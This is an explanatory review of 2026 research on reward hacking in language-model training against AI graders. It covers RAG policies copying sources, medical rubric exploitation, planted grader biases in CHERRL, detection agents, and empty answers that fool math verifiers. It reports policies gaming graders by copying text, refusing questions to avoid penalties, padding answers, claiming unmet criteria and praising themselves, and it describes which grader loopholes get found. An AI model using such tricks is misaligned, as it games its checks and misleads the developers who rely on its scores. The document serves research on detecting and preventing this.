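| Task | Fooled the default grader | Fooled the commit-first grader | Solved by Claude Opus 4.8 | Solved by Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
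| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With the default grader, both duration runs had recovered by the last round and were producing correct programs. With commit-first judging, one run ended at 96% on the held-out tests, and the other ended at 67% despite a score of 0.99. In that second run, the grader's own solution also passed 67% of the held-out tests, and it wrongly accepted malformed durations. The search appears to have settled on the grader's mistake.

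This is consistent with Zhou's bound, which limits false acceptances to cases where the grader is wrong but does not make those cases rare. It also shows how optimisation can raise the rate of false acceptances towards the bound. Two models working separately will seldom make the same mistake, but a search that rewards agreement with the grader's solution can find and keep answers that repeat the grader's mistake.

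Gozel suggests asking a grader to solve the tasks before relying on it, and checking its solutions against tests it has not seen. Each model made 12 attempts, which cost about 15 pence in total for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3 pence for Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither model ever solved the duration task, which was a useful warning about relying on them to grade it. The attempts also explain the surprising result that only 4 of 96 programs for the interval task fooled Haiku, the smaller and cheaper model, under the default settings. Haiku solved that task every time, while Opus usually made a mistake similar to the one it later praised, so skill at the particular task mattered more than a model's general strength.

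But three attempts are too few to predict the outcome reliably. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task once in three tries, yet commit-first judging worked perfectly in both runs. If the model's true success rate was one in three, the chance of starting both runs with a correct solution was only one in nine. A third run might have locked in the interval bug. The method also requires trustworthy held-out tests, and a developer who had them for every task could score the programs directly. It is most useful when a developer has such tests for only a sample of tasks.

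The experiment was small. The other two of the four tasks were so easy that the model wrote correct programs from the first round, which left nothing to game. All four tasks failed the admission rule that Gozel had set in advance, but Gozel ran them anyway and disclosed this as a design error. Two of the 13 held-out tests checked for things that the tasks had not asked for, but removing those tests changed none of the counts of programs that fooled the evaluation.

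Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated graders, and so has a commercial interest in showing that they fail. The tasks, tests and records of every run are public, so others can recheck the counts, but the code that ran the search is not public.

### Copying the source text

Commit-first judging needs an answer that can be matched, but many systems write long answers based on retrieved documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A common way to grade these answers without a reference is to measure faithfulness, the share of sentences that the retrieved passages support. A policy can raise this score by copying the passages.

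Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, worked out why. If a share ρ of an answer's sentences are copied, its faithfulness is:

faithfulness = support rate of own sentences + ρ × (support rate of copied sentences − support rate of own sentences)

In one human-labelled dataset, the passages failed to support 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves and 1.9% of those they copied. At these rates, an answer with no copied sentences would score 87.8% on average, and one made entirely of copied sentences would score 98.1%. The policy can therefore gain about ten points by copying, without getting better at writing true sentences or answering the question.

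Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO. The grader was a small model that checks sentences against the passages. They also tried two common countermeasures: a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its original behaviour, and a direct penalty for copying. "Empty" sentences in the table are ones that the question alone supports, such as "the song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

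| Training | Faithfulness | Text copied | Average length | Empty sentences | Refusals | Match with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

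All three kinds of training raised the faithfulness score but made the answers match the known ones less often. The copying penalty reduced copying, but the policy switched to raising its score by declining to answer, which it did for nearly two-thirds of the questions. Its match with the known answers was the worst of all.

In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (November 2026), Nagori describes how a format penalty, which developers often add to prevent gaming, made copying worse. Nagori trained RAG models on measures of word overlap that take little compute and stand in for what reference-free graders reward. Across six matched sets of runs, the copy rate was 0.27 with only a cleaning step against gaming, but reached 0.99 with the format penalty.

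Nagori then tested policies on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with known answers. The original models averaged 51% accuracy and the trained policies 21%, counting only answers that a policy itself stated. Among 12 retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). A reference-free grader would still have rated the copied text as highly faithful.

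Copying did the most damage when it replaced the answer. When a policy answered first and then copied, the answer was still usable, but the reader had extra text to skip. Some policies also learned to repeat the question inside marked tags, which did not reduce accuracy.

Average scores can also hide part of the problem, because they leave out answers the grader failed to score. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used grader, returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the original models' answers to the same questions. When that many answers are missing, the average is a poor measure of the policy, so developers should report how many answers a grader failed to score.

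Pham and colleagues propose changing what earns the reward instead of adding penalties. Their method credits a sentence only if the policy wrote it, the passages support it, and the question alone does not. GRPO normally gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so a copied sentence benefits from the good ones around it. Their method instead compares each sentence with all the sentences written in response to the same question, and always gives copied, empty or unsupported sentences the lowest advantage in the group.

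They tested four models on five datasets. At the median, the method cut the error rate of the policies' own sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported sentences by 46%, according to graders not used in the training. Human annotators confirmed that errors fell. Two other graders, which compared whole answers, rated the trained models' answers about as good as those of the untrained models.

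## Experiments that train models on rubric scores

In most of those experiments, graders decided one thing, such as whether an answer was correct or whether the sources supported it. Medical advice can fail in many ways at once, so developers often train models on rubric scores instead. A rubric lists exactly what the grader should look for, which should make the grader harder to fool. But a policy can still raise its score without improving. The grader may credit the policy with criteria it hasn't met, or the policy may meet more criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. In May 2026, the data company Scale AI published *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which measures the two problems separately.

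### From verdicts to a reward

Their reward combines the grader's verdicts on all the criteria into a number from 0 to 1:

reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old baby's fever, and the rubric has three criteria:

- The answer says that the baby needs urgent medical care (weight 5).
- The answer explains how to take the baby's temperature (weight 3).
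- The answer recommends aspirin (weight −2, which the formula counts as 2).

An answer that urges care but mentions neither thermometers nor aspirin scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Adding a recommendation to take aspirin lowers the score to 0.5. A blank answer scores 0.2 because it doesn't recommend aspirin.

Rao and Callison-Burch's formula, which subtracts points for faults and divides by the total of the positive weights alone, would give 0.63, 0.38 and 0. GRPO uses only relative scores, so the two formulas have the same effect in it unless theirs has raised a negative score to 0.

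### Credit for criteria the policy has not met

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on medical and scientific questions. In each field they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with gpt-oss-120b, which is stronger and costs more to run. Every 25 training steps, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the same rubrics to grade the model's answers to 300 test questions, but the panel's grades did not affect the training.

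The study's main measure is the exploitation rate, which is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader marks it as met now but marked it as unmet 25 steps earlier. For example, if the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 40 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a total weight of 26, the rate is 65%.

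| Training grader | Field | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning. Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, were no safer, as their medical exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

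The researchers collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs and had language models sort them by cause. Three kinds of error recurred (the examples here are invented):

- The grader accepts part of a requirement (36% of cases). A criterion asks for a drug's dose and its daily maximum, and the answer gives only the dose.
- The grader fills in something the answer never states (35%). A criterion asks the answer to say that antibiotics don't work on colds. The answer says only that viruses cause colds, and the grader treats the rest as implied.
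- The grader accepts something related but different (29%). A criterion asks for a warning that a drug raises potassium levels, and the answer recommends regular blood tests.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both graders and barely changed during training.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the policy got worse on HealthBench late in training, so the rising exploitation rate wasn't only a sign that real improvements were running out. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With gpt-oss-120b as the training grader, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising until the end of training or very near it, so a developer watching only those would have seen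 no reason to stop.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), another Scale AI study, found the same reversal with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. On difficult HealthBench questions, the score GPT-4o-mini gave the trained model rose to 72%, while the score from a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell. On science questions, the stronger grader's score dropped 22 points from its peak.

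### Qualities the rubric leaves out

A better grader doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical policy that gpt-oss-120b had trained, using 500 questions. When given the rubric, the panel models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same models preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%.

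The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. In the comparison without a rubric, the researchers told the judging models to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model, so the 78.4% partly depends on these instructions.

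Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused the decline by rewarding additions. A language model classified 12,956 criteria by what the grader has to check. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, compared with 8.6% for those that reward accuracy or leaving something out. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add a disclaimer to almost any medical answer.

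For a given question, answers that met more of the "include" criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims rather than less accurate ones.

This evidence is correlational. Length, rubric scores and errors rose together in the same training run, and the researchers didn't retrain the model with a different mix of criteria to see whether the decline disappeared. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence about causes in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting a known bias in the grader.

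### Changing the reward to find the cause

Two later studies did change the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to how the reward adds up criteria. Suppose the fever rubric had two more easy criteria, advising fluids and advising the parent to keep a record of symptoms, each worth 3 points. An answer that meets all the easy criteria but never says the baby needs urgent care would score (3 + 3 + 3 + 2) / 16 = 0.69. One that gives only the urgent advice would score (5 + 2) / 16 = 0.44.

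The study found this weakness in real medical rubrics before any training. Naming an extra item in an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording can shift the reward.

Training Qwen3-4B on such rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, averaged over three runs. But its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then sorted the same criteria into a few groups, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none, so verbosity alone doesn't explain the loss. The full method, which also cancels a group's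 credit for certain failures, such as delaying urgent care, scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

Judges in this study also compared the answers without a rubric, and their preferences varied widely by subject. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine and almost always preferred the trained one in creative and other writing. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in 90%. Judging without a rubric is evidently not a reliable standard by itself, and the harm Mahmoud and colleagues found in medicine may not extend to every field.

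Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, kept the usual sum but added a penalty for useless or false material. They used the same base model and collection of rubrics as Mahmoud and colleagues. Their grader splits an answer into sentences and calculates its precision, the share of sentences that are both factually correct and needed to meet the rubric. The reward combines this with coverage, the ordinary rubric score. With equal weight on each, the formula is:

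reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

An answer with 80% coverage and 25% precision gets a reward of 0.38, while one with 70% coverage and 60% precision gets 0.65. Padding an answer can therefore lower its reward even when the added text meets another criterion.

After training with the ordinary reward, the model's medical answers beat the original model's only 10.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% after training with the new reward. Coverage was about the same. On HealthBench questions, the win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. These comparisons used the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues, which ask for much the same qualities as the new reward, but the model trained with the new reward also won under other instructions. These results are the best evidence so far that missing penalties cause much of the decline, at least in medicine.

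### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Checking a policy with a panel of leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no grader, which they call the self-internalization gap:

1. Show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each test question.
2. Calculate the average log-probability that the policy gives each token of those answers, once with the rubric in view and once without it.
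3. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it.

If the averages are −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write what it would if it could see the rubric.

In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two measures that both rise during training will usually correlate, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's peak would have lowered the panel's score by at most about 0.13 points out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training grader's peak.

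The signal can't detect what a rubric leaves out, because it measures how closely the policy imitates answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the gap kept closing until the end of training, although the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

In the same test, much of the task consisted of guessing the criteria. Before training, the panel gave the model's medical answers 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Training with GPT-4o-mini never raised the score for answers written without the rubric above 0.38.

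### How far to trust the reference panel

The panel consists of language models, which may share errors with the training graders. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. gpt-oss-120b did about as well, scoring just over 80 in both fields, while GPT-4o-mini scored lower, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

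By this measure, the panel is no more accurate than the stronger training grader. Some of the new credits the panel rejected in the gpt-oss-120b runs may therefore have been correct. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because all three models must reject a criterion, but the unanimous verdicts matched the experts no better than individual members' verdicts did. The test also used answers from older models that had not been trained against these graders.

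The researchers trained each configuration only once, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not the randomness of training. The later study's three runs make it unlikely that the medical decline was due to chance, though that study used a different policy and different measures.

### Why fixed rubrics go stale

Even a good rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once every answer in a group meets a criterion, that criterion no longer affects GRPO's updates. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a run in which all eight answers eventually got full marks on 41.2% of questions. *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that a rubric can also be too strict at first and give every answer a low score.

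Training also produces behaviour that the rubric's writers didn't foresee. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, cite policies that learned to call their own advice highly relevant, which often convinced the grader. In *OPD Before RL*, the policy increasingly claimed to have met the rubric when it had left out the explanation the rubric required.

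Fixed rubrics can also miss improvements. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives credit for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant detail about solubility gets the same score as one that usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

Rezaei and colleagues add criteria to the rubric at every training step. For each question, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the system adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric and grades the policy's answers against the full list.

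They also prove that the error in each training update is at most the total weight of the missing criteria, multiplied by a factor that depends on the policy. Adding criteria that matter therefore lowers this limit. However, the proof assumes that quality is a weighted sum of criteria, which the experiment with grouped criteria gives reason to doubt. It also doesn't cover the harm from adding bad criteria.

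The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The ranges cover two versions of the method, one that took the comparison answers from the original model and one that took them from the previous training step. The researchers trained the model on general questions for the first three rows and on expert science and mathematics questions for the last two.

| Test | Before training | Fixed human rubrics | Rubrics with added criteria |
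|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0% | 46.4% | 54.0–55.0% |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2% | 28.0% | 30.4–31.5% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 50.0% | 52.4% | 55.7–56.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 34.7% | 36.2% | 37.6–38.1% |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 79.2% | 79.9% | 80.0–80.5% |

The added criteria helped on every test, but much of the large gain on AlpacaEval disappears when win rates are adjusted for length. Fixed rubrics alone raised the win rate there by 16 points without raising the length-adjusted rate. On the two tests with known answers, the added criteria raised scores by at most two points over fixed rubrics.

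New criteria worked better when the model wrote them by comparing two answers. When it wrote them from single answers, the AlpacaEval win rate reached only 48.1%. Adding a standard list of requirements to every question gave 44.4%, slightly worse than the human rubrics alone.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a language model uses search results to write a permanent set of criteria for each question. At each training step, it reads the reports from the model being trained and proposes new criteria that reward useful discoveries or penalise faults. For example, if the model being trained starts copying sources word for word to improve its citation score, a new criterion can penalise this. The system discards new criteria on which all the reports score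 the same and keeps a limited number of the rest, choosing those whose scores vary most.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research, which costs far more to run. Rewriting the rubrics accounted for only a minor part of the gain. Training with only the permanent criteria lowered scores by at most two points, though the difference was still growing as training continued. In a separate short test, basing the permanent criteria on search results raised scores by about one point.

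*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes less of the rubric, replacing a criterion only when all eight answers in a group get full marks on it. In one case, eight video scripts all contained the elements the user had requested, so the criterion for including them was replaced with one on whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script scored zero because its ending revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

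The researchers tested several methods on script writing with Qwen3-4B, averaging four training runs for each.

| Rubric during training | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Fixed, separate for each request | 71.98 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted to scripts | 70.37 |
| Replacements that reward desired qualities | 73.96 |
| Replacements that penalise observed flaws | 75.80 |

Rewriting a rubric therefore does not always help. The adapted DR Tulu method did worse than fixed rubrics, perhaps because it changed criteria that were still useful. However, it was designed for research reports, where new facts keep turning up. GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and scored the results, so it may have favoured scripts that suited its own criteria. But people who compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing their origin also preferred the flaw-based version, by 38 to 13, with nine ties or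 unresolved cases.

Replacement criteria can also stop exposing weaknesses. In the second pass through the data, all eight scripts got full marks on about a quarter of the new criteria that had initially exposed a weakness and stayed in use.

Concentrating on the criteria that best separate the answers is risky, because a wide spread in scores may mean that some answers fool the grader. Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives such criteria more weight. On difficult HealthBench questions, a model trained this way scored 27.0% with the stronger grader late in training, compared with 28.2% for one trained on the ordinary reward. They also tried ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. This raised the score to 30.1%, and on science questions from 50.4% to 57.4%. They trained each version only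 once, but random omission also helped in most of their tests with smaller models.

Other recent methods differ mainly in when they update the rubric and who writes it. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) updates the rubric only where the rewards in a group have become nearly identical. *EvoRubrics* trains the rubric writer alongside the policy, using the same base model for both. *MetaRubric* (2026) revised 45.2% of its HealthBench criteria during training, and its results suggest that the order of the revisions matters as well as the final wording.

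When the rubric changes along with the policy, a rising score may reflect easier criteria instead of better answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also warns of feedback loops, in which the policy's habits shape the criteria that then reward those habits. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* suggests keeping a stable core of requirements, such as factual accuracy and safety, and changing only the detailed items. Guan and colleagues' system already does this by adding new criteria to a fixed base rubric. For the final comparison, Tian and colleagues scored every policy on the same twelve measures, which stayed fixed during training.

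## Experiments that plant, predict and reduce grading loopholes

In ordinary rubric training, nobody knows the true quality of a policy's answers at each step. Graders also have several biases at once, so even when gaming is obvious, it is hard to tell which bias caused it or when it began. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues, a team led from Tsinghua University, published CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), a test environment that avoids both problems by giving a grader a flaw the researchers chose.

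### A clean score plus a bonus

In CHERRL, two copies of the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, read every answer. One applies the rubric and gives a "clean" score. The other checks only whether the answer has a particular feature, such as praise for itself, and awards a bonus if it does:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

If the planted feature adds a bonus of 0.5, an answer with a clean score of 0.4 earns 0.9 and beats a better answer that scores 0.7 without the feature. The policy learns from the combined reward, but the researchers record the clean score and the bonus separately. If the reward keeps rising while the clean score stalls or falls, the policy is gaming the grader by using the planted feature. The clean score excludes the planted bonus, but it still reflects any other biases of the model that gives it.

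Wang and colleagues planted four preferences: for particular words, a rigid three-part layout, warm phrases and self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each preference on two datasets, HealthBench and a set of instructions called VerInstruct. Gaming appeared in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were warm phrases on VerInstruct and the rigid layout on HealthBench, perhaps because the model seldom wrote that way on those tasks and so rarely earned the bonus.

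The researchers count gaming as starting at the step where the average bonus has passed one threshold and the feature's frequency among the highest-scoring answers has passed another. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often.

| Training data | Planted preference | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset of gaming | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
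| HealthBench | Warm phrases | 1.02 | step 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | step 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid layout | 0.86 | step 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 | 23.7 |

The last column gives scores on HealthBench for the first three models and on IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the others. Training on the clean score alone raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3. All six models that gamed the grader scored lower than the models trained on the clean score alone, and four scored lower than the untrained model.

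Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, didn't always show the damage. The VerInstruct model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on it, versus 8.5 after clean training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the comparing model favors some of the same features as the first grader. If so, a second grading model is a poor substitute for a test with known answers.

### Which planted flaws the policy found first

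The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature is more common in good answers than in weak ones. Suppose 20% of good answers and 10% of weak ones contain a certain phrase. The odds are 0.20/0.80 for good answers and 0.10/0.90 for weak ones, so the ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in weak answers. The researchers calculated the ratio from the first 60 steps, before any gaming began.

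In both datasets, the features with higher ratios led to earlier gaming, probably because training on good answers also reinforces whatever features they contain. Self-praise appeared mostly in weak answers, so the clean part of the reward initially discouraged it.

The evidence is limited to three features per dataset, and a random order would match perfectly in both datasets one time in 36. The order persisted when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0. But the odds ratio ignores how often the policy uses a feature. A feature that appears in one in a thousand answers earns few bonuses, however closely it is associated with good work.

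Once gaming began, it usually spread quickly, except with the rigid layout, which was hard for the policy to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the other three at least 95% of the time but the layout only 66% of the time. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus.

### Finding the onset in training logs

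Because CHERRL identifies when gaming starts, it can also test tools that detect it. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs containing only the prompts, answers, rubrics and combined scores that a developer would normally have. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses which feature is spreading, counts it at several training steps and narrows down when it began to rise sharply.

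The table compares this agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with a simple monitor that reads three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The costs are averages over four of the six runs.

| Detector | Total error over six runs | Runs missed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent (Qwen3.5-plus) | 120 steps | 0 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 steps | 0 | $0.06 |
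| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 steps | 0 | $1.56 |
| Simple monitor (Qwen3.5-plus) | 217 steps, over three runs | 3 | $0.003 |

The detection agent was within 16 steps of the reference date in five runs. It was 82 steps late on the rigid layout, but that feature spread so gradually that the reference date could be anywhere from step 301 to 443, depending on the thresholds. The simple monitor did badly because it judged each step in isolation, where an answer with a friendly ending looks normal, and showing it the scores didn't help.

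The agent was better at identifying when the gaming began than at identifying its cause. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, it named growing length as the cause, although its evidence included the favoured phrase. A version of the agent using Qwen3.5-397B-A17B identified when self-praise began on HealthBench to within one step, but blamed a formatting template. A developer who acted on these diagnoses would have left the real flaw in place.

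All six runs involved gaming, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about healthy training. The planted features were also easy to spot in the text. A policy that learned to make subtly wrong medical advice sound convincing would be harder to catch by counting phrases.

### Fixed inputs that fool graders

Knowing before training which flaw a policy will exploit would be more useful. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict this for flaws that graders already have. They studied answers with no real content that some graders mark as correct, such as stray punctuation, an opening phrase with no working after it, a bare claim to be right, or text posing as a system message. Some graders accept these even when they have the correct answer for comparison.

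The researchers tested 14 such patterns on eight graders, using 471 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B accepted one pattern on 86% of the problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much newer model, accepted one on 85% but almost never accepted the others. By contrast, Qwen3.8-27B accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of the problems, and xVerify-0.5B-I, a tiny model built for checking answers, accepted none on more than 0.4%.

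An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this weakness. Six of the graders had balanced accuracies between 0.93 and 0.99 on the policy's normal answers. Fine-tuning one of them, a small DeepSeek model, as a verifier raised its balanced accuracy from 0.933 to 0.979, but it also raised the model's acceptance of one empty pattern from 13% to 63% and of another from 37% to 61%.

### Exposure as a prediction

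A grader's weakness matters in training only if the policy happens to produce something that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculate a pattern's exposure, the number of times per training step that the grader would initially reward it:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the grader accepts

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers at each step. It produces one pattern in 3% of them, and the grader accepts that pattern 60% of the time, which gives 256 × 0.03 × 0.60 = 4.6 rewarded answers per step. It produces a second pattern in 1% of answers, and the grader accepts that one 90% of the time, which gives 2.3. The policy should come to favor the first pattern because it earns rewards twice as fast, although a test of the grader alone would point to the second. According to a formula fitted to the main runs, 4.6 and 2.3 rewarded answers per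 step lead to gaming at around steps 58 and 119, respectively.

To test the idea, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. By itself, this policy produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too few to be rewarded even once in a typical training step. They therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing about a quarter of them with the patterns. They gave each pattern a share of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% and rotated these shares across three starting policies, so that how often a policy produced a pattern did not depend on how often graders accepted it.

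They then trained these policies with GRPO for 300 steps, using only a grader's verdict as the reward, while a hidden program checked the answers. They considered gaming to have begun when the share of wrong answers that used a pattern and fooled the grader had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row.

| Graders | Starting policy | Problems | Runs | Runs with gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
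| Four main graders | Seeded with patterns | Hard | 12 | 7 |
| Four main graders | Seeded with patterns | Easy | 12 | 0 |
| Three further graders | Seeded with patterns | Hard | 9 | 5 |
| Most vulnerable main grader | Not seeded | Hard | 3 | 0 |

In all 12 runs with gaming, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the product of a pattern's acceptance rate and its frequency. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of the runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. In 5 runs it ranked first on neither rate, so only their product identified it.

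These 12 runs all began from one of three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. In a more demanding follow-up, the researchers seeded just two patterns for each of six new starting policies, and these made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In every pair, the pattern with the higher exposure was either the rarer one or the one the grader accepted less often. The researchers recorded their predictions before training, and exposure correctly predicted which pattern would win in all six runs. Gaming also began within the predicted range of steps each time, though earlier than the middle of the range.

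Exposure has a smaller advantage over the acceptance rate alone in predicting whether a policy will exploit a given pattern at all. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, exposure scored 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the acceptance rate. A grader that rejects a pattern nearly every time is safe from it regardless of the policy, and none of the six runs with xVerify led to gaming.

### Why gaming appeared only on hard problems

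The untrained policy solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. Graders accepted the empty patterns equally often on both, but GRPO gave accepted answers an advantage about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems, averaged over early training. An answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted in a group of eight, but only about 0.35 if it is one of seven accepted.

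This agrees with Zhou's finding that the risk of gaming is greatest where a policy is usually wrong. The two sets of problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain all of the difference.

Exposure predicts only the first loophole. Once a policy uses that loophole in most of its answers, repeating it gives an answer little advantage over the rest of the group. A pattern that the grader accepts even more often can then replace it if the policy still produces that pattern occasionally. This happened in three of the six follow-up runs.

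Blocking the winning pattern is therefore a weak defence. In two runs the researchers added a rule that rejected the previous winner, and another pattern took its place after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Across all four runs that they repeated with one pattern blocked, exposure correctly predicted the new winner in three, while the acceptance rate alone predicted none.

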